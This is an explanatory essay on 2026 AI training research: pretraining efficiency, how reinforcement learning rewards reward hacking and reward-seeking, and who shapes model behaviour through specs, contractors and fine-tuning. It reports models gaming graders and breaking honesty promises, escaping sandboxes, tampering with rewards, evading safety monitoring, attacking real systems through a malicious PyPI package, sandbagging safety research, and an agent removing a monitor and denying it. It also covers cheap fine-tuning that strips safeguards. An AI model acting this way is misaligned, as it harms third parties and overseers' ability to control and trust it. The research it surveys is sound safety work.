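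The case for better methods is much stronger at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Chow estimates that GPT-4.5 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in capability, though Anthropic still needs a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

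Larger runs and better algorithms can also reinforce each other. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new architecture saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A company that spent two years improving its methods without a successful large run would see most of the benefit at once when it scaled up. Brockman's description of Spud sounds a lot like this.

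### How far efficiency can go

Magic, a startup that builds coding models, gives the most detailed public figures on pretraining efficiency in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It compared its own runs with leading open base models, measuring loss in bits per byte. The test material was its private code, research papers and maths problems, none of which were in its training data. For the maths test, the open model Kimi K3 wrote step-by-step solutions and Magic kept the correct ones.

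| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, run of about the same quality | Magic, largest run | Magic's compute advantage over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 times |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 times |
| Maths solutions | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 times |

The matching run used about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost roughly $0.5 million. The largest run used ten times as much compute and cost about $4 million. Magic estimates that reaching the same quality with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

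Magic limits the claim in its title to a more than tenfold advantage because it could not test the newest models directly. Its advantage over Kimi K2 on code is 31-fold. Kimi K3's published results suggest that it is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, so Magic's advantage over Kimi K3 would be about 12-fold.

After a few large bets, Magic's progress came from combining tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and choice of data, whose gains multiplied. Thirty changes that each improve efficiency by 8% would together improve it tenfold. Many ideas that helped very small models did nothing for large ones, which is consistent with Davidson's point from the other direction.

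The advantage varies a lot with the text and the comparison model. On maths solutions, it is 127-fold over DeepSeek V4 Pro but 15-fold over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A purely algorithmic improvement should not depend so heavily on the comparison model, so differences in training data must account for some of the advantage. The gains may also be shrinking with scale. On code, the step up to the matching run lowered the loss by 0.020 and the next step lowered it by only 0.008, although both apparently increased compute about tenfold.

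Even with these reservations, Magic's results make a large efficiency gain at OpenAI or Anthropic easy to believe. Magic has far fewer chips than either company, yet it spent only a few million dollars to outperform the best open base models it tested.

### Reinforcement learning as a source of pretraining text

Better data may also be part of the explanation. Raschka expects some future gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Companies may also now be pretraining on text that RL helped to produce.

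A reasoning model attempts a large number of problems, a grader discards the wrong solutions, and the developer adds the remaining ones to the pretraining text for the next base model. That model learns from these solutions by ordinary next-token prediction. For code, where OpenAI had reportedly been short of good text, the grader can be a test suite, and every program that passes becomes a new training document.

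When a model is pretrained on text written by models trained with RL, any resulting improvement counts as a pretraining gain, although RL made the text possible. This label can be arbitrary. DeepSeek's base model reached 78.1% on AIME after SFT on examples that came mostly from a model trained with RL. If DeepSeek had put those examples into its next model's pretraining corpus, much the same learning would have counted as better pretraining. The K2 Team has already moved in this direction by putting records of agents' work into mid-training.

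According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a company facing a limit on pretraining loss could also blur the line between pretraining and post-training by moving next-token prediction into the RL stage. Its base model would then look weaker than the finished model's total training would suggest.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much of its 2026 pretraining text came from earlier models, so this cause is plausible but unmeasured. If the amount was large, part of the 2026 improvement in pretraining loss came from the successful RL of 2024 and 2025, and the credit can't be cleanly divided between pretraining and RL.

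### Doubts about the curve

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

Random error from a small test set is the weakest objection to the measured improvement. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out code. The standard error of an average over n tokens is s/√n, where s is the spread of the loss from token to token. With a spread of 2, the error would be 0.02 for a test set of only 10,000 tokens and 0.006 for 100,000, while the loss fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Tokens from the same file are related, which makes the error larger, but comparing models on the same text cancels much of it. The more serious risk with a small sample is that its code is unrepresentative.

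O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, raises a more serious problem, the choice of tokenizer. OpenAI's known tokenizer change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. But if the new tokenizer splits code into 5% fewer tokens, correcting for it raises the old rate of improvement from 0.022 to about 0.033 a year and lowers the speed-up from sevenfold to between four- and fivefold. A second, unannounced change could explain the whole fall since GPT-4.5 only if it split the same code into 15% more tokens. That would make the model slower and more expensive to run, so OpenAI had little reason to do it.

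The growing share of code in training data is the hardest objection to dismiss. A base model trained on more code gets better at predicting code even if it improves at nothing else, especially if the added code resembles OpenAI's. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in the test set, later models trained on similar output would predict that code even better. The capability indexes show no break, which is what one would expect if this effect were large.

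Two results weaken this objection. Ivanov's regression on open models gave nearly the same result for loss on code, web text or a mixture, and Magic's advantage over DeepSeek was about as large on research papers as on code. But both results concern models from companies other than OpenAI. OpenAI could settle much of the matter by publishing each model's training compute and its loss in bits per byte on several kinds of text.

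So some of the sevenfold speed-up is probably an artefact, and a real improvement of three to five times the old rate is easier to defend. Anthropic's curve supports a smaller change, and it is a useful check because a separate company measured it on separate code.

### Did saturation force the shift?

Pretraining recovered quickly even though the supply of human text on the web grew only slightly between 2024 and 2026. This suggests that developers had not turned to RL because text had run out. OpenAI could fix whatever held it back in those years without much more web text, and Anthropic's loss fell over the same period.

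A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Fresh human text may have been scarce in the areas that mattered most, and companies may have made up for the shortage with synthetic text, graded solutions from reasoning models, and training methods that help models learn more from each token. If so, scarcity changed how developers pretrain but didn't stop them, and post-training helped revive pretraining rather than replace it.

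Money and chips still explain the shift to RL better than saturation of pretraining does, because RL was much cheaper to scale up. SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute had fallen to 7% by the end of 2026, the year OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly. A small share of compute therefore doesn't show that a training stage has stopped working.

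A future plateau in these curves will need the same caution. According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Such a delay would keep the loss flat regardless of how much text is available.

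## What reinforcement learning does to a model's aims

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting existing text, while RL rewards whatever the grader scores highly. As post-training's share of compute has grown, more of training has come to depend on graders.

RL pushes a model towards what the grader scores highly, whether or not the developer wants it, and more RL pushes harder. How much harm this does depends on how often the grader's scores differ from what the developer wants, and on whether a model that learns to exploit one grader also behaves differently in other settings.

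### A test suite that accepts the wrong program

Suppose a developer asks for a program that counts the days between any two dates, and the grader runs it on three pairs of dates. A proper solution has to handle leap years. But if the model can see the tests, it can instead write a program that returns stored answers for those three pairs. Both programs score 1, even though the second is useless for any other dates. If one of eight attempts is a proper solution, one uses stored answers and six fail, GRPO gives both passing programs an advantage of +0.75 and makes both more likely.

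Let q be the probability that the model tries stored answers, h the chance that they pass, and s the chance that a genuine attempt passes. The average score is qh + (1 − q)s. As the log-odds of trying stored answers rise, the average score changes at the rate

$$q(1-q)(h-s)$$

and RL moves the log-odds in proportion to this rate. With q at 5%, four kinds of task give very different results:

| Task | Genuine attempt passes (s) | Stored answers pass (h) | Push towards stored answers |
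|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible to solve properly | 0% | 100% | +0.048 |
| Hard | 20% | 100% | +0.038 |
| Easy | 95% | 100% | +0.002 |
| Hard, with extra hidden tests | 20% | 0% | −0.010 |

RL pushes a model toward shortcuts most strongly on tasks it can't solve, and hardly at all on easy ones. When the tests are hidden, RL teaches the model to avoid shortcuts instead. Developers who give a model harder problems to keep it learning therefore also need better graders. Consistent with this, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a disproportionate amount of misaligned behaviour comes from environments that allow cheating or can't be solved without it.

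### From one shortcut to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is much older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described in 2016 how an agent in a boat-racing game collected points instead of trying to finish the race. That agent could do no harm outside its game. A language model that passes a test by cheating might learn only a trick for one kind of problem, such as date problems, or it might learn to look for weaknesses in every test or to put a high score ahead of its instructions. The score is the same in each case, so the grader can't control which lesson the model learns.

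Evidence from simpler agents suggests that the goals a model learns depend on what stands out during training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how an agent's goals generalise.

In February 2026, during a production training run, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from other training tasks that did mention one. The model had also learned to raise its score on a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

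More serious misbehaviour can spread too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, which found that models trained on overt reward hacking also misbehaved on prompts unlike those in training. In a related 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own RL environments. Models had exploited each environment in real training runs, or reviewers had found it to be exploitable.

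The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm for them. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked the systems of Anthropic and of third parties. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

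The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. The environments were real, but the mixture was artificial because all 80 were flawed. Another language model also simulated the results of all the model's actions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

### Do models learn to follow the grader?

A model that follows its developer's intent behaves the same as one that follows its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

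They trained two copies of the same model on about 20 million tokens of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewarded a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

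$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader rewards it}} - \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader rewards the opposite}}$$

where logit means log-odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version of the test, which described only one party's preference, didn't work. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership would want that style too. The new version solved this problem by describing two parties with conflicting preferences. The group checked it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time.

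The group then tested checkpoints from OpenAI's capabilities-focused RL run for o3, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed relatively little.

In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Some versions of the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others said the reverse.

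| o3 checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

With about 300 attempts in each condition, chance can't explain a difference this large. The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before it read any documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded completion. When it read that the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early checkpoint, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

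The RL run was real, but the researchers constructed the beliefs and the choice between honesty and completion. The checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the honesty comparison covers only two points in one run. The documents could also have favoured one party in a way the researchers didn't notice.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to a different model, Olmo 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect. Although this was a course project, it is a reason not to assume that all RL on checkable problems produces reward-seeking. Olmo 3 probably had much less RL relative to its pretraining than the strongest commercial models, and it may also know less about how developers train and grade models. Either could explain the difference, but nobody has tested which does.

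Training on reward hacking itself had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained this way. Behaviour shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version. The original had only ordinary post-training, so some reward-seeking was present without any deliberate attempt to create it.

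Reading a model's chain of thought is a poor substitute for this kind of test. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader at similar rates (30% and 32% of transcripts), even though the grader affected their honesty very differently. Models can also recognise the test, and some wrote that they should side with users because graders would reward that.

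Evidence from the internal activity of production models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so part of that reward had depended on the representation.

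RL can change a model in ways other than making it follow a grader. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had put less effort into some safety research without saying so, and that the drop in effort had grown during RL.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers often add more kinds of environment to make a model's skills more general, but this variety may also make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

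The formula for the date problem shows why. Suppose each of K environments has its own shortcut, and the model can also use a general strategy of working out what the grader checks. When a strategy is rare, q(1 − q) is almost equal to q, so its log-odds rise at a rate of about qd, where d is its advantage in score over a genuine attempt. Its probability then grows as

$$\frac{dq}{dt} \approx d\,q^2$$

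and, starting from q₀, it becomes common after about 1/(dq₀) updates. A shortcut that works in one environment gets only 1/K of the updates and takes K times as long. The general strategy gets updates from every environment.

Suppose the model initially uses each local shortcut 1% of the time in that shortcut's environment and the general strategy 0.01% of the time. Both have an advantage of 0.8, as in the hard task above.

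| Environments | Updates before local shortcuts become common | Updates before the general strategy becomes common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 12,500 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| 100 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 1,000 | 125,000 | 12,500 |

With few environments, the model learns local shortcuts long before it learns to think about graders. With more than 100, the general strategy of thinking about graders dominates, even though it started out a hundred times rarer. Only the ratios matter, because real updates are much smaller. In an earlier toy model, from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the environments must similarly be for it to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

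This calculation assumes that what the model learns about one grader carries over completely to the others, which is unlikely. It also assumes that every environment is flawed. Doing what the developer intended is a general strategy too, and with accurate graders it scores just as well as reward-seeking. If only 10% of environments reward the shortcut, the average advantage of reward-seeking falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and reward-seeking takes ten times as long to become common. Fixing 90% of those environments would slow it tenfold again.

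Perfect graders would remove the advantage of reward-seeking, but they would not remove reward-seeking from a model that already had it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets full marks, so training has nothing to penalise.

### Flawed environments and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic has described in unusual detail how flawed environments got into its production training. By spring 2026 it was building environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, so not every flagged environment rewarded cheating. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because staff had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

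That summer, Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a September assessment, Anthropic described four such incidents, one of them from January. An outside company had built exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems had leaked to get into a security company's database.

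The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a separate test where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for all these tests, as is normal when measuring cyber abilities.

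In August, Anthropic suggested that the incidents happened at least partly because it failed to remove every flawed environment. The 80-environment experiment makes this plausible, because a model trained on such environments took similar actions in simulations. But the experiment shows only that flawed environments can cause this behaviour, not that they caused it in Mythos 5.

The September assessment divides the problem into recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in order to finish the task, and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

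Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It appeared in some RL transcripts, but its rate did not rise during training, so the environments probably did not reward it directly. Flawed environments therefore explain the recklessness better than they explain the biased reasoning that excused it. The tests also contributed, because the models had been given false information about internet access and one fictional target had the same name as a real company.

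### Using RL to fix the problem

RL is also one of the main ways developers train honesty and care, so using less of it would not necessarily make a model safer. In the September assessment, adding more alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic also found that these environments can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking.

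Newer models behave better but still not well. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks updated RL and alignment environments account for the decline in biased reasoning. Comparing the models can't confirm this because the models also differ in other ways, but the experiment with added alignment environments supports it more directly.

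Højmark and colleagues are less confident that training against bad behaviour will work on a reward-seeking model. The model might learn only that graders penalise the behaviour in certain situations, and keep its underlying aim. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The disclaimers that Mythos Preview learned to add are a small example of how a reward for honesty can produce something other than honesty.

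Repairing the graders avoids much of this difficulty because it removes the benefit of cheating. After the April freeze, Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. It considers this work a major reason its production models are less dangerous than the model it trained on 80 flawed environments. But the production models also went through alignment training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two remedies.

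Another remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the flawed grader in place. The developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so taking it no longer violates instructions. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies, including MacDiarmid's, that found this partly prevents cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour. They also cite a 2026 study that found the method can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

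Graders can also consider how a model reached its answer. In a discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one participant argues that rewarding outcomes favours whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Others reply that rewarding outcomes alone is a choice, and that a grader could reward a good outcome only when the model reached it by principled reasoning.

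A model under pressure to write acceptable reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought for this reason, though it found in 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. Monitors need the chain of thought to be informative, but it can mislead them even without such training. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

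Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining loss would push companies towards RL, but relying more on pretraining has its own drawback, because models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing their reasoning down.

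## Who decides how a model behaves

The people who run post-training largely decide how a commercial chatbot talks to its users. A company's staff write down how its model should act, and they or their suppliers pick the training tasks and build the graders. The millions of people who wrote the web pages, books and code in the pretraining corpus did not choose how the model would behave. Those who run post-training have much less control over what the model knows, and others may be able to change its behavior by retraining it after its release.

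### The written rules

OpenAI has published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Each rule has an authority level. Users and developers can override the defaults, which cover matters such as tone and format, but not the hard rules, which mostly forbid things like helping with catastrophic or physical harm. For example, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but it can generally make fun of a user who asks it to, despite the default against abuse.

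In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The division of power stayed the same. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

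A few changes matter. OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the highest authority level to one that users can override. A new rule at the highest level requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to do this when it attacked real systems. OpenAI also removed passages about loving humanity and being curious, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that these are more than style, but OpenAI alone made the decision for everyone who uses its models.

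Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, which it updated in January 2026. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that the company wrote it specifically for Claude, to define the model's ethos. The Model Spec, by contrast, is written mainly for people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) describes how the constitution also explains the reasons behind its principles more fully, so that Claude can apply them in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution applies to mainline, general-access Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

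Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude itself uses the document to write synthetic training data, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. The constitution therefore shapes both the examples to imitate and the judgements about which answers are better.

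OpenAI is less specific. It calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour the company wants without prescribing how to train for it. Different behaviours, such as following instructions and expressing uncertainty, often need different training techniques.

### How a rule about refusing reaches the model

Refusals show how much work lies between writing a specification and training a model to follow it. An earlier version of the Spec had a chapter called "Stay in bounds", which OpenAI intended to cover every reason for refusing a request. Someone then has to turn such a chapter into training data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish that data, so an openly published training recipe is the best source on this step.

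Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) post-trained the models in *Alignment Pretraining* on data that the Olmo team had assembled for Olmo 3. The SFT data contains 2.15 million conversations, of which about 150,000 (7%) concern safety and come from three public datasets. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used 270,000 pairs of answers, 26,000 of them about safety, with one answer in each pair marked as better. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

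The choice of examples matters as much as the rule, because a company can have a clear rule against deception and still train very little on it. The safety examples in this mixture mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic language. Few involve deception or power-seeking by the model itself. When Tice's team tested its models on those subjects, one that had behaved well before post-training behaved slightly worse afterwards. The team attributes this to the mismatch between the safety examples and the subjects tested.

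If reinforcement learning follows, a grader interprets the rule again. No automatic check exists for whether a refusal was right, and Lambert notes that developers now rely heavily on language models as graders where such checks are missing.

Suppose the rule forbids helping people to harm themselves or others, and a user who claims to be a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. The model writes eight answers. Two refuse, and six give the dose along with advice about overdoses. The advantages under GRPO depend on the grader's instructions:

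| Grader's instruction | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of a helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fail any answer that states a dangerous dose | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Fail any unnecessary refusal | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Both instructions are reasonable interpretations of the same rule, but they train the model to behave in opposite ways. Someone who wants to know why a model refuses too often would learn more from the grader's instructions than from the published document.

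Even with good data and graders, the model may not follow the rule. OpenAI gives several reasons why its production models don't fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version, accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, or miss unusual situations. A model can also produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and behave differently elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions that in the week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

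### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the two documents and compare a released model's answers with them. OpenAI has also published Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. The company reports that compliance has improved broadly from model to model, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

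Such tests can show that a model breaks a rule, but not where the behaviour came from, because the training examples and the graders' instructions are private. A needless refusal could come from the Spec, a badly chosen dataset or one contractor's idea of caution. Outsiders also can't test models that a company uses only internally.

OpenAI's promises about its own conduct are even harder to verify. It commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time spent on the site. An outsider could notice if a model pushed products, but would find it hard to distinguish friendliness from a subtle preference for answers that keep people talking.

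Publishing a document like this is becoming normal. Microsoft released its own in September 2026. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) find that developers around the world have begun publishing them, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. For now, each company decides what its document has to cover and how closely its models must follow it.

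### Suppliers and hired experts

People outside the company make many of the detailed decisions. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that AI laboratories hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake. These contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward, often in a rubric that lists what a good answer contains. If a doctor's rubric gives a point for recommending a specialist, the model will learn to recommend specialists, even if the company's rulebook doesn't mention the subject.

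The firms that build RL environments have a similar influence. Most were young companies with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, and most sold their environments under exclusive contracts without publishing them. Anthropic bought from more than a dozen suppliers. OpenAI used fewer and was building its own team to produce such data. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI also feeds data from these programmes into mid-training, so a contractor's choices can affect a later model before its post-training begins.

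A few people write the rules for a model's behavior, but far more people shape the model, each handling a small part. The company has the final say because it can reject or repair any training environment. But it has to notice the problem first, and Anthropic often failed to do that before its April 2026 review.

### Anyone can retrain a released model

Developers who release a model's weights give up final control over how it behaves. Cursor and Amazon have post-trained other developers' base models. According to SemiAnalysis, Cursor and Windsurf could post-train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources because they had data from their own users. In such cases, the company that sells the product decides when the model refuses and how it works, and the original developer influences the model only through its earlier training.

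Customers can also fine-tune a finished model on their own examples, usually for one narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this can change a model's behavior far outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security holes, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The model then gave misaligned answers to a wide range of other questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In similar experiments, models have recommended self-harm or expressed a wish to take over the world.

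Betley's team also ran a control that presented almost identical code as material for a security course. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. Since the code had barely changed, the apparent intent behind it must have affected what the model learned.

Later experiments reproduced the effect with other models and other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), none of Llama-3.3-70B's answers were misaligned before fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and 40.7% were afterwards. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from Olmo 3 7B rose from under 5% to over 40% after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The rates depend strongly on which questions the researchers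 ask, so they aren't comparable between studies.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurdly wrong advice. This is a risk for companies that check their fine-tuning data carelessly, since they would miss subtle errors. Mixing ordinary chat into the data may help a lot. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice mixed with ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time, and the researchers credit the chat data with limiting the misalignment.

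Researchers still dispute why such a narrow lesson spreads. One explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character that the model already contains. The persona study found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data acted through the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and that these directions existed before the fine-tuning. Suppressing them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from the model's internal activity beforehand, even in the version that had only been pretrained.

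This is good evidence that earlier training shapes how a model goes wrong, but earlier training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have tested the competing accounts on different models and data, which makes the accounts hard to compare. It also cites evidence that models trained on insecure code seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on wrong advice give directly harmful recommendations. A single hidden villain persona would not obviously produce both patterns.

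### Expensive to build, cheap to alter

In November 2026 Lambert warned that cost was quickly making complete post-training at the frontier inaccessible to outsiders, as had happened with pretraining by early 2023. RL tasks have grown long, which raises the cost. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Using language models as graders adds to the cost, and so does monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Lambert thinks the problem can be solved, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

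Altering a finished model costs very little by comparison. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes far fewer. The group's own attacks took 17 hours on two GPUs for about 10,000 steps. At that speed, 300 steps on its 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about one GPU-hour, or $2 at the rate DeepSeek used to calculate its own costs. If the cost grew in proportion to size, the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost around $200, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek spent on post-training R1-Zero and R1.

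Someone with $200 can remove a model's refusals or spoil its character but can't teach it to do a week of software engineering. Lambert's warning therefore concerns who can build capable models that behave as they choose, and who can study how that training works. Once a model's weights are public, nearly anyone can undo the developer's choices. The developer of a closed model can at least filter requests and answers, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

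### What pretraining still decides

O'Brien's group tested whether a safeguard would last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. They pretrained models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about biology that could help with biological weapons. The stricter filter dropped any document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of harmless knowledge that stood in for dangerous knowledge, given in a format where they couldn't compare the possible answers, and their general abilities did not suffer.

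The group then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than post-training safeguards had lasted. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, failed quickly even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles.

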